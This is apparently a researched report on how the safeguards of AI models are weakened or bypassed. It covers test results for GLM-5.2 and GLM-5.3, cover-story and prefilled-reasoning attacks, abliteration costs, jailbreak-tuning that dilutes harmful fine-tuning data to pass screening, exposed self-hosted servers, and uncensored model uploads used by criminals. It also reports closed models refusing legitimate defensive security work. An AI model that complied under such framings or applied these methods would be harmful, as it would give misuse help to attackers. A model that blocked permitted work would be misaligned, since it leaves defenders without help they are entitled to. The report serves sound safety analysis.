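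The evaluators downloaded the weights and ran them on rented data-centre processors, with Z.AI's recommended system prompt and sampling settings and maximum reasoning. They added no filters, and they also ran DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, two other Chinese open-weight models, without filters. For the safeguard tests, they used GPT-5.5 and several versions of Claude Opus through their providers' services, with the same filters the public encounters.

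This fairly compares what users of each kind of model would face, but it does not isolate the quality of the safety training. CAISI also warns that results could differ on Z.AI's own service, especially for safeguards.

The first test consisted of 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, covering planning attacks, writing malicious code, sabotage and evading common defences. CAISI gave every request a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, because defenders legitimately need help with many of the same tasks. It sent each request first without a jailbreak, then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks was most effective on that model.

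GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both ways. CAISI also counted how many relevant details each answer contained, since a model can appear to comply without giving useful information. The best jailbreak tended to reduce the amount of detail in GLM-5.2's answers, which a count of refusals alone would not have shown.

GLM-5.2 never refused in the second test, a very different result from the first. CAISI gave the model 10 tasks from ExploitBench, a public test built on real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It works as an agent, running tools and reacting to the results over as many as 300 messages. CAISI recorded how far each model got before it or its provider's filters stopped the work.

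Ten tasks are too few to establish that the model would never refuse. Even if it refused a quarter of such tasks on average, it would refuse none of the ten about 6% of the time. All ten also concern the same piece of software.

GLM-5.2 did not refuse this work, but other models did it better. Across the 41 flaws in the full ExploitBench, it completed 21.4% of the possible steps towards a complete attack, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40.7% for GPT-5.5. However, CAISI tested those two with their outer safeguards switched off, to find the limits of their ability.

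The third test used a private set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models, but far more than the US models, and its answers contained more relevant detail. Jailbreaks often made those answers less detailed, as they had in the cyber test. CAISI did not check whether the biology answers were correct, so the result shows how willing the model was to answer, not how much its answers would help someone. On *BioTIER*, GLM-5.2 had a refusal score of 33.4%, and none of the open-weight models scored close to the leading closed ones.

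CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily models can be misused, because it tried to get harmful help only through prompting. It did not test copies with their trained refusals removed, though it notes that abliteration and other methods can remove them.

The effect of removing refusals depends on the task. It could be large on the 30 malicious requests, most of which the model declined, but the exploit tasks produced no refusals to remove. The bound also covers only the model's willingness, not whether an edited copy's answers would be correct or useful.

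### Malicious questions and neutral tasks

GLM-5.2 refused to discuss attacks with people who stated bad intentions, but it built attacks when no motive was stated. CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent help with offensive hacking "in the absence of overtly malicious framing". An attacker doesn't have to state a motive, so a test that uses only openly malicious questions can make a model look much better protected than it is.

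CAISI's two cyber tests differ in format as well as framing. One uses single questions and the other uses long technical tasks with tools, and a model might refuse less in the second format however the purpose is described. Rerunning the exploit tasks with a stated malicious purpose would have separated the effects of format and framing, but CAISI did not do this.

Saebo and colleagues found the same permissiveness across a wider range of software. They built 430 tasks from known vulnerabilities and split each into three assignments. The model had to find and explain a flaw, then demonstrate it, and finally write a working exploit. Depending on the flaw, the demonstration was either harmless or close to an attack. Security experts rated how much work would remain to turn each demonstration into an attack. The researchers classed the 430 exploits and the 273 more dangerous demonstrations as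 risky, and the rest as safe.

The researchers told every model how to decline an assignment if it had safety concerns. Out of 1,290 assignments each, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five, and GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, refused none. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro had ten refusals, but all of them came from a filter run by the company hosting it. The researchers used hosted copies of all three models, and a self-hosted copy of MiMo would not have had that filter.

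The three open-weight models also succeeded between 59.3% and 63.6% of the time on the risky assignments whose results the researchers could check automatically. In a smaller experiment, the researchers added an explanation to the request, such as that it was for a university assignment or a paid security test for a client. This made little difference to DeepSeek, which already rarely refused.

The safety nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them, The Next Web reports. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

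SaferAI's result on hacking agrees with the results of CAISI's exploit tasks. Its result on biology seems to conflict with the *BioTIER* score and with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than its Chinese rivals. The choice of questions probably explains the difference. Dual-use tasks have legitimate as well as harmful purposes, so a model trained to decline only obvious requests for weapons would be unlikely to refuse them. SaferAI's result does not show that GLM-5.2 never refuses requests.

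Refusing is also sometimes the wrong answer. Five of the seven closed models that Saebo and colleagues tested refused every demonstration and every exploit, including 157 demonstrations that the experts had rated lower-risk. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, closed models refused to help Hugging Face with critical defensive work, and the company turned to open-weight models, including GLM-5.2.

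Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that systems that can stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics within a week. They disagree about who gains more from a permissive model, but both accept that GLM-5.2 is permissive.

The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) avoids this difficulty by testing only harms that are almost universally condemned and have no legitimate use. It also gives credit for answering harmless requests, so a model cannot score well by refusing everything. Like CAISI, Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models locally without filters and tests closed ones through their developers' services. But a model could score well on the index and still help with every neutral exploit task, because the index leaves out most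 requests whose acceptability is disputed.

### Servers left open to strangers

People other than the owner can use some self-hosted models. Ollama, a popular program for running models, accepts connections only from the same computer by default, but one configuration change opens it to the internet. Anyone who finds such a server can then use the model without an account, payment or hardware that can run it.

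SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, scanned for these servers over 293 days with the internet-mapping company Censys and found 175,108 in 130 countries. Fewer were available at any one time, since 36% appeared only once. About 23,000 servers that appeared more consistently produced most of the activity.

At least 201 servers, or roughly one in 870, had system prompts that explicitly told the model to drop its safeguards. This is a minimum count and should not be treated as a rate, because SentinelLABS could see only the prompts that servers revealed in their responses, and counting prompts misses models whose refusals someone had removed from the weights. These prompts also show only what the owners wanted, since a model may keep refusing despite its instructions. The remaining servers were not necessarily well protected, because they too ran without a provider's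 monitoring.

Most of these models were far weaker than GLM-5.2. The most common families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, and the most common size was 8 to 14 billion weights. These models are better suited to writing spam and phishing messages in bulk than to building browser exploits. The server's owner pays for the electricity, so a stranger can produce these messages for free. Nearly half of the servers also advertised tool use, which might let a stranger run code or reach data on the owner's systems.

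Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who leads security research at SentinelOne, told Reuters that people were using this spare capacity for all kinds of purposes, "some of it legitimate, some obviously criminal". A cloud company can shut down an abused server that it hosts, but many of these servers were on home internet connections, where no such company is in charge. SentinelLABS could not identify the type of network for 16% to 19% of the servers.

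## What apps, APIs and fine-tuning services allow

A company that sells access to a model can supervise every exchange, whereas nobody supervises a model on an unguarded home server. The company decides which parts of a conversation customers may write, which requests reach the model and who may have an account. Apps, APIs and fine-tuning services differ in how many of these decisions the company leaves to the customer.

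### Who writes which part of the conversation

A chat appears on screen as separate messages, but the model receives them as one long text divided by markers. Many recent models also write reasoning before each reply, in its own part of the text. The model continues from wherever the text stops, and it has no separate record of who wrote the earlier parts.

In a consumer app, users write only their own messages and perhaps a few personal preferences. API customers normally write the system prompt as well. Many APIs keep no memory between calls, so the customer's program sends the whole conversation each time and can include replies the model never gave.

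A provider can also let customers write the opening of the model's next reply, which is called prefilling. Prefilling can make a reply start in a particular data format, but it can also exploit the weakness that Qi and colleagues found in the first few tokens of an answer. A provider can prevent this by rejecting prefilled text, without retraining the model. Someone who runs the weights at home can write any part of the text, including the model's reasoning.

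### Fable and Mythos

A provider can vary a model's safeguards without changing its weights, as Anthropic does with its most capable models. In June 2026, it launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos has some of the safeguards lifted.

Fable's extra protection comes mainly from filter models, which Anthropic calls classifiers. According to Anthropic's customer help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, they look for offensive hacking, many biology questions that could serve either peaceful or harmful ends, and certain work on building advanced language models. They also block attempts to extract the model's reasoning. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including requests, files and search results, so a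 document can trigger a block even if the user typed nothing suspicious.

In the apps, a blocked request usually goes to a weaker Claude model instead of ending in a refusal. At launch this was Claude Opus 4.8, which lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic still sends offensive hacking requests to Opus 4.8 but now sends biology requests to the newer Opus 5. Both models have their own safeguards and may block the request again.

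Rerouting allows Anthropic to make its classifiers broad, because a false alarm inconveniences the user less than a refusal would. Malicious requests are rare, so even an accurate filter flags mostly harmless ones. Suppose 100 requests in a million are malicious, and a filter flags 99% of those and 2% of the rest. It would flag 99 malicious requests and nearly 20,000 harmless ones.

Anthropic said at launch that its classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Some users are affected more than others, though, and the company advises against using Fable for professional biology research or drug development.

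Customers with a legitimate need can ask Anthropic to lift particular safeguards. At launch, Anthropic planned a programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry classifiers but keep the hacking ones. By November 2026, organisations could apply for Mythos through separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI also requires organisations to register before they can use its models that are best at exploiting security flaws, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports.

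A provider can also look for patterns across many requests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it announced that it would keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' clouds. It also charges for some requests that its classifiers block before any answer appears, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. A hosted service can then ban the people it catches, according to an Axios story summarised on thenote.app.

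Anthropic reports that Fable 5 made no progress on offensive hacking tasks while its classifiers were on, but nobody tried to evade the classifiers in that test. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for weaknesses. In more than 1,000 hours, they found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many kinds of harmful request. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test.

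Anthropic thinks completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, so it aims to make them take so much time and effort that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. This approach requires monitoring the attacker's attempts, but someone with a self-hosted model can try jailbreaks in private as often as they like.

Anyone who obtained Fable's weights would also have the weights behind Mythos, without the classifiers, rerouting or identity checks. Because Anthropic has not released the weights, it was able to suspend access to both models after the June launch and later restore it.

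### When the app and the API differ

The same model can behave differently in a company's app and through its API, because some safeguards are on by default in only one of them. Anthropic's classifiers check requests to Fable in both, but only the apps automatically switch blocked requests to a weaker model by default. API customers must set up this switching themselves, and until they do, a blocked request stops, which makes the API's default stricter.

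Updates can also reach different services at different times. Anthropic changed Fable's biology classifier on its own services on August 6, 2026, and the change was to reach the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds later. Until then, biologists using Fable through those clouds still had the old classifier.

A dispute over election information shows that it can be hard to tell which safeguards a test has covered. Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots with real voter questions on behalf of the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG). McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

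Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of McQue's story, reports that in October's data, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. In 5.9% of answers, the errors could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or out of date about one time in three, Microsoft Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

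IFPG did part of the research through an API. Michael Aciman, an Anthropic spokesperson, said that some of Claude's safeguards might therefore have been inactive. IFPG replied that it had separately compared Claude's answers through the API and on the web and found them similar.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because a company can write instructions for its app about how to handle election questions, and a developer using the API starts without them. Aciman said that Anthropic had recently updated the default instructions on its consumer site, Claude.ai, to improve its responses to requests for voting advice. But he said only that safeguards may have been off, while IFPG had compared the app with the API. IFPG made that comparison internally, and Bot Mutiny includes no figures from it.

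Missing safeguards could explain why a model failed to send a voter to an official website, but they less easily explain why Claude said the registration deadlines for a Michigan district were later than they really were.

In its own test, NPR asked five chatbots which candidates to support in New York races. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, all except Google's Gemini gave lists of candidates to some of the voters NPR had invented. Aciman defended Claude's two lists as responses to the criteria in NPR's prompts.

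In January 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers and others tested five models on voters' questions through developer interfaces, and rated half of the answers inaccurate. The organisers warned in the Las Vegas Sun that answers from these interfaces do not always match those from the public chatbots.

Google has sold access to its Gemini models through both the Gemini API and Vertex AI, its cloud platform. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Jailbreak-Tuning* that the two had substantially different safety behaviour, so results from one might not hold for the other.

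### Fine-tuning as partial access to the weights

Customers of a fine-tuning service change a private copy of a closed model without seeing its weights. They cannot use abliteration, because that requires reading the model's internal activity and editing specific weights. But fine-tuning alone can remove refusals, as Qi and colleagues showed with GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023.

Many providers now use software to screen the examples that customers upload, and it can reject the training job if it finds harmful material. A provider can also test the fine-tuned model with harmful requests before the customer uses it, and filter its answers afterwards.

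Screening fine-tuning examples is difficult because a set of them can weaken a model's refusals even if most look harmless. Murphy and colleagues, a team led by the research organisation FAR.AI, tested the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then offered for fine-tuning. OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock, which offered fine-tuning for Anthropic's model, screened the examples, but Google's Vertex AI did not.

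The researchers used what they call jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to be especially susceptible to a particular jailbreak. They mixed a little harmful material into a much larger set of harmless examples to get past the screening. They then scored each model's answers to 60 harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, based on whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answers were.

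The most effective form of jailbreak-tuning consistently scored close to the maximum. With GPT-4o, ordinary training on harmful examples scored about 0.35, while even a milder form of jailbreak-tuning scored 0.7 or more. An AI model did the scoring, and it may have given high scores to answers that were convincing but wrong.

The training usually did little damage to general ability. Of the four OpenAI models the researchers checked, three scored about the same as before on a broad knowledge test, and GPT-4.1 mini scored lower. Jailbreak prompts used on their own often make answers less useful, as CAISI found with GLM-5.2. Fine-tuning could therefore give a malicious customer better answers than a jailbreak prompt, as well as fewer refusals.

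The screening had some value even though the researchers got past it, because forcing an attacker to dilute harmful examples can limit the damage. The benefit depends on the model. Google did not screen, so the researchers could compare a diluted set of examples with an entirely harmful one. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, the entirely harmful set produced a harmfulness score around 50 percentage points higher. On the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, the difference was only 10 to 20 points, probably because the diluted set was already so effective on that model.

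Murphy and colleagues ran similar experiments on two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Nobody screens the training examples for such models, and a training run took about 15 minutes on data-centre processors. On the closed services, a run took between 1.5 and 4 hours and cost about $50 on average. An ordinary user can easily afford either, although designing an attack that passes screening also takes skill.

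The study concludes that anyone who releases a fine-tunable model also releases its "evil twin", which is just as capable and can be used for any harmful purpose. This is nearly accurate for open weights but too strong for a closed service, where the provider can filter the altered copy's answers or delete the copy.

These results describe the services as they were in 2025. A provider can change its screening, limit which models customers may train, or stop offering fine-tuning at any time. The only Claude model in the study was Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024. Anthropic had released far stronger models by the time of the study, but a customer who removed Haiku's refusals did not gain those models' abilities.

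### Three ways past GLM-5.3's refusals

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared what an attacker can do with different degrees of access. In simulated attacks, simple techniques got past the safeguards on Z.ai's open-weight model between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models.

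*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports 50 runs in each of three conditions. In the first, the researchers told the model that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise. In the second, they wrote the start of its reasoning as if it had already decided to go ahead. In the third, they used abliteration.

| Condition | What the attacker must control | GLM-5.3 complied | Could a Claude API customer do the same? |
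|---|---|---|---|
| Cover story | The wording of the request | 64% | Yes, but Claude refused |
| Prefilled reasoning | The start of the model's reasoning | 92% | No, the API does not allow it |
| Abliteration | The weights | 100% | No, Anthropic does not release the weights |

Claude therefore passed only one of these tests by refusing. API customers lack the access needed to attempt the other two. The experiment is good evidence that closed access blocks some attacks, but it does not show that Claude's trained refusals would survive if someone had its weights. Experiments on other models suggest that they would not.

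Even the cover-story comparison is uneven. Safeguarded Claude models can have classifiers around them as well as safety training, and the classifiers may have helped block cover-story requests. Testing GLM-5.3 behind Z.ai's own filters would be a closer comparison.

Out of 50 runs per condition, the cover story succeeded in 32, prefilled reasoning in 46 and abliteration in 50. The increase from the cover story to prefilled reasoning is too large to attribute to chance, but the further increase of four runs with abliteration could be chance. Even with no refusals in 50 runs, the true refusal rate could be as high as about 6%.

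The cover story matters most for ordinary users because it requires no technical skill. If each attempt had an independent 64% chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one success about 95% of the time. The result also fits CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 built exploits when nobody stated a malicious purpose. Altering the weights would add little for a person who can try again, but it would help more with a long automated attack, where a refusal at any stage could end it.

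Altering GLM-5.3 was fairly cheap. Anthropic used about 2,200 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time, which cost roughly $4,400. Before the edit, the model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests in a separate test. Afterwards it refused between 2% and 12%, and its performance on science questions did not drop.

Anthropic estimates that a team experienced with the method would need closer to 600 GPU hours, or about $1,200. By that estimate, an experienced team could avoid nearly three quarters of what Anthropic spent. Both costs are far above Arditi and colleagues' estimate of under $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion weights. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, but its size alone does not explain the gap.

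Even $1,200 is above Zhang's lowest budget band, which ends at $1,000. But a small group could easily pay it, and only one group has to, because others can then download the modified model. Modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release.

### Anthropic's interest and Z.ai's account

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 is a cheap alternative to Claude. Anthropic's report ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. Vonk, who often argues in favour of self-hosted models, thinks Anthropic's concern could be genuine and also good for its business.

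The commercial interest is a reason to want outside confirmation. Outsiders can repeat all three conditions on GLM-5.3 because its weights are public, but they can repeat only the cover story on Claude. Believing that an edit removes GLM-5.3's refusals requires little trust in Anthropic, since independent researchers have done the same to many other models.

Anthropic's broader judgement is harder to check. Fasano and colleagues write that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards significantly increase the hacking capabilities available to malicious actors, though they acknowledge that defenders can benefit too. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert as saying that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model as of October 6, 2026.

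Z.ai said it had protected GLM-5.3 by adding systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and by training the model to reject malicious tasks, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). It also held back the weights for two weeks, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported.

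A researcher at Concordia AI welcomed the delay as a sign that Chinese developers were managing the risks of open weights in a more sophisticated way. Concordia also has an interest here, since it wrote its risk framework for open-weight models with Z.ai.

Fasano and colleagues, by contrast, say that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards". Much of the disagreement comes from treating the service and the download as the same product. Of the service's safeguards, only those trained into the model come with the weights.

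The unmodified model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, so Anthropic's wording is too sweeping. But Z.ai's list of protections also poorly describes what someone who downloads the model faces. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes Z.ai's guardrails as temporary, in contrast to the permanent registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Models on other companies' servers

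GLM-5.3 is too large for almost any private computer. Its 320 billion weights take up about 640 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Even at 4 bits each, they take up about 160 gigabytes, twice the memory of the single data-centre processor that can run OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model. Most ordinary users who want GLM-5.3 will therefore need a copy run by Z.ai or another company.

The developer of a closed model can set conditions for the companies that host it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude through their clouds, where Anthropic's 30-day retention rule still applies and its classifier updates eventually arrive. Z.ai, by contrast, published GLM-5.3 under the same permissive MIT licence as GLM-5.2, so hosts don't have to keep Z.ai's filters.

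Some hosts add their own filters, as the company hosting Xiaomi's MiMo did in Saebo and colleagues' tests. Others may add none, or may accept prefilled text that a stricter provider would reject, which could let a customer try the prefilling attack from Anthropic's experiment without downloading anything. A developer's safety tests are therefore a poor guide to what a third-party host's customers can do, unless the host has kept the same safeguards.

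Some companies charge for models that refuse less. One startup says it abliterated GLM-5.3 itself and now sells access through an API, according to famesystems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). It offers the model for offensive cyber operations, testing AI agents and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Customers cannot download the altered weights.

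A service like this removes the two main obstacles for an ordinary user, who no longer needs the skill to edit a model or the hardware to run one. Access can also be cheap. In one of Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. That run would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's API prices, though a company selling a modified model may charge more.

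The customer gives up privacy in return. The host receives every request and can give its records to the police, just as Anthropic or OpenAI can. This may matter little to a security professional who is tired of refusals on authorised work, but someone planning a crime has a stronger reason to run a modified copy on hardware they control instead.

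## Modified copies that are ready to use

People have already altered thousands of open-weight models to remove their refusals and posted the results. Someone who wants a model without refusals can run one of these copies, which takes no more skill than running an original.

### From the original release to a home computer

Several parties usually contribute to a modified copy. The developer publishes the weights, and someone with the necessary skill weakens the refusals through abliteration or fine-tuning. That person uploads the altered model, most often to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. Someone else may then compress the weights and post the smaller files on a separate page. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 4 gigabytes, so an ordinary laptop can run it.

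The download page shows each copy's name, description and usually its number of downloads, so a newcomer can see which copies are popular. Many of the files use GGUF, a format designed for running models on home computers, and free programs can open them directly.

Compressing a modified model does not restore its refusals. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of how criminals use models without safeguards, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) sent 55 harmful requests to each of 12 compressed copies and to the larger models they were made from. The larger models answered 71.9% of the requests without a common refusal phrase, and the compressed copies 68.1%.

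Whoever alters a model pays the cost only once. If Anthropic had published its $4,400 edit of GLM-5.3 and 10,000 people had downloaded it, the cost would have been 44 cents per download, and none of those people would have needed to know what abliteration is. They would also have been spared the trial and error, because a skilled person can discard several failed versions and publish the one that works.

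### A survey of 8,608 repositories

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, measured how common these copies had become on Hugging Face by September 2025. Sokhansanj searched names, tags and descriptions for 18 words and word fragments, such as "uncensored", "unsafe" and "roleplay". Excluding image generators and other models that do not write text left 8,608 repositories (pages of files, usually for a single model) from 1,303 accounts.

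Sokhansanj then sent 50 requests to 20 of the modified models and to five unmodified ones. The requests covered fraud, disinformation, physical harm and breaches of European and Chinese rules. Sokhansanj avoided published test questions, in case the people who altered the models had trained on them. GPT-5 graded the answers. On a sample of 300, it agreed with Sokhansanj 99.7% of the time about whether the model had complied.

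On average, the modified models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified models. For requests such as writing phishing scripts, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%. Larger models were not consistently more compliant than smaller ones.

These averages come from two different groups of models rather than from pairs of copies and their originals, so the choice of models could explain part of the gap. One of the five unmodified models complied with 39% of the requests, while the others complied with 18% or fewer. The gap is still far too large to dismiss. However, Sokhansanj chose the 20 modified models by favouring large, recent ones that could run on a single 96-gigabyte processor, so their average may not hold for a typical upload.

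The keyword search produces both false positives and false negatives. A model with "roleplay" in its description may be an ordinary storytelling model that still refuses dangerous requests, and the search would miss an altered copy whose uploader avoided all 18 terms.

The five most popular accounts supplied 60.6% of the 43.1 million downloads that Sokhansanj could trace, and the top 20 supplied 85.8%. (The paper's abstract attributes the 60.6% to the top 5% of accounts, but the results show that it belongs to just five accounts.) One account held 1,593 repositories. Most of the accounts seem to belong to individuals or small groups, so a handful of hobbyists do much of the converting and publishing.

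Download counts don't measure how many people use these models. Someone who runs a model on a newly rented machine may download it again each time, while a copy that someone gets from a friend isn't counted. Hugging Face also gave no figure for 837 of the repositories. For comparison, one popular unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads at the time, nearly as many as the whole collection.

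The figures also do not show that most downloads went to home computers. Repositories labelled as compressed made up 47.5% of the collection but 10.1% of the downloads. Sokhansanj relied on the labels without checking the files, so these shares are uncertain. Still, many downloads may have gone to rented servers or to people altering models themselves.

### Why the counts differ

At the end of May 2026, NPR reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. By July, the site had more than 6,500 models that uploaders had labelled as abliterated or uncensored, or with the name of a popular removal tool, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. Two earlier counts are higher because they included more kinds of model.

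| Source | Date of count | What counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 2024 | Abliterated models | About 600 |
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Text models without effective safeguards, however they came to lack them | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Text models matching any of 18 search terms | 8,608 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Abliterated models | Over 6,000 |
| Transformer | July 2026 | Models with any of three labels | Over 6,500 |

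Lin and colleagues' total includes 8,647 compressed copies. Without these, it falls to about 2,950. They classed only 548 models as abliterated, probably because they put compressed copies of abliterated models in a separate category and relied on uploaders to disclose their methods.

Their total also includes models that never had safety training. The most downloaded model on their list, with about 20 million downloads, is the first version of Mistral 7B, which its developer released without moderation. The number of "uncensored" models is therefore larger than the number of those whose safeguards someone has removed.

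NPR's two figures are the most reliable evidence of growth, because both are counts of abliterated models on the same site. By those figures, the number available grew about tenfold in roughly two years. They do not measure how many people use the models, and many of the 6,000 may be copies of the same few alterations.

### How modified copies answer terrorism questions

Tech Against Terrorism, a counter-terrorism organisation, included two modified copies in a pilot benchmark in July 2026. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. It had listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them. It sent each request once, without a jailbreak or follow-up question, and worded the requests in three ways: with a stated wish to cause harm, with no stated purpose, or as research.

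The two modified copies, which third parties had made and published, complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals. Another 15% contained a warning that the request was dangerous, followed by an answer.

About a third of the responses gave uplift, meaning help beyond what the person could have found in public sources. If each model gave about the same number of responses, uplift from the two modified copies makes up at most 7% of all responses, so most of the uplift came from models whose safeguards had not been removed. Changing only the stated purpose, from causing harm to doing research, raised compliance from 17% to 42%.

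Modified copies probably make the most difference on subjects where other models usually refuse. The models refused roughly 80% of requests about explosives, but complied with roughly two thirds of those about avoiding detection, planning with AI agents and autonomous operations.

A model can comply with a request without giving useful help, so Tech Against Terrorism also compared answers on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons with the results of equivalent web searches. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the public material, and nine gave accurate instructions that someone could follow. At least seven of those nine were unmodified, since only two of the models tested were modified copies.

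Two copies are too few to represent thousands, and Tech Against Terrorism chose them as a worst case. For the other models, the results are a minimum, because a real user can rephrase a refused request.

### What people build with them

Lin and colleagues wanted to find models that lacked safeguards, including those whose descriptions didn't say so. They collected 17,104 text models from Hugging Face and traced each one to the models and training data it was built from. A model trained on harmful examples, for instance, is likely to lack safeguards.

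The researchers labelled 1,218 models as lacking safeguards and 1,218 as having them, then trained a neural network to classify the rest using the connections and each model's description. This method classified 98.9% of the labelled models correctly, compared with 74.2% for keyword matching. Its mistakes included flagging a small Llama model that Meta had given safety training.

As a further check, the researchers ran 84 of the models they had flagged as lacking safeguards. These answered 69.3% of harmful requests without a refusal phrase, compared with 23.1% for 22 models with safeguards. A flagged model may therefore still refuse a fair number of requests.

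The team next looked for services that used such models. It used settings pages, users' discussions and network traffic to identify the models behind 65 websites advertising uncensored text. Of these sites, 52 used at least one open model without safeguards. Sexual role-play was the most common service, on 37 sites, and ten sites offered help with hacking or malicious code. In 25 of the 52 cases, the models' licences barred commercial use, so those terms had done little to stop the operators.

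The researchers also gathered 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found at least 32 that involved these models. The true number may be higher because criminals do not always name the model they use. Twenty of these listings promoted services, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a private alternative. NPR describes a similar exchange on a cybercrime forum, where one user wanted AI help with scam calls and another recommended an automated tool for removing refusals.

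This is good evidence that criminals are interested in modified models, but weak evidence of how much crime the models cause. Lin and colleagues did not count attacks or victims, and most of the services they found sell sexual role-play instead of hacking. But some of that role-play is criminal or abusive. One service had role-play prompts about child sexual abuse, and some users kept getting around its rules against them.

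### What still limits ordinary users

The most common size in Sokhansanj's collection was about 8 billion weights, small enough to fit on a mid-range gaming graphics card with 16 to 24 gigabytes of memory. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* that GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes, about nine times what a 24-gigabyte card holds. The copies that people can easily run at home are therefore much weaker than the strongest open-weight models.

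Hosted services let people use models that their own hardware can't run, but these services used to offer few modified models. In October 2025, Sokhansanj checked a large service that sells access to many companies' models and found one uncensored model among 529. Since then, at least one startup has begun selling access to a modified GLM-5.3.

Modified copies also vary in quality, and careless editing can damage a model's abilities. Severe damage seems uncommon among popular types of copy. In Sokhansanj's tests, 2.6% of the modified models' answers were nonsense and another 0.6% were errors, but the tests did not check whether the other answers were correct. Uploaders write their own descriptions, so users often lack independent checks such as reviews, and download counts measure only popularity.

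A person must also be able to act on an answer. Someone who asks for a program can run it to see whether it works, but someone who asks for a chemical procedure may not discover a mistake until the procedure fails or injures them. The people who most need the model's help are also the least able to spot its errors, and they still need materials and equipment. Acting on an answer is easier in hacking, because a model working as an agent can test and correct its own code.

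None of these limits prevents a model from encouraging someone who is planning violence, and even a small model with poor chemistry knowledge could do so. Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a US counter-terrorism research centre, told NPR that some abliterated models respond to violent plans with cheerful enthusiasm. He worries about the effect on a person with no other social contact.

### The case for models without refusals

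Philipp Emanuel Weidmann develops a popular tool that automates abliteration. He told Transformer that the process "turns a model into an answering machine", and he denies that it does anything more. He compares AI models to search engines, which criminals can also use. His main objection to restrictions is political. He told NPR that a few large companies decide what a model may discuss, and that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently.

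Security testers make the more practical argument that a refusal can block authorised work, because finding a flaw involves many of the same steps whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, sees clear risks in giving these models away but accepts that they help professionals investigate vulnerabilities, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of Transformer's report. Hunter says police could use a modified model to simulate terrorist attacks.

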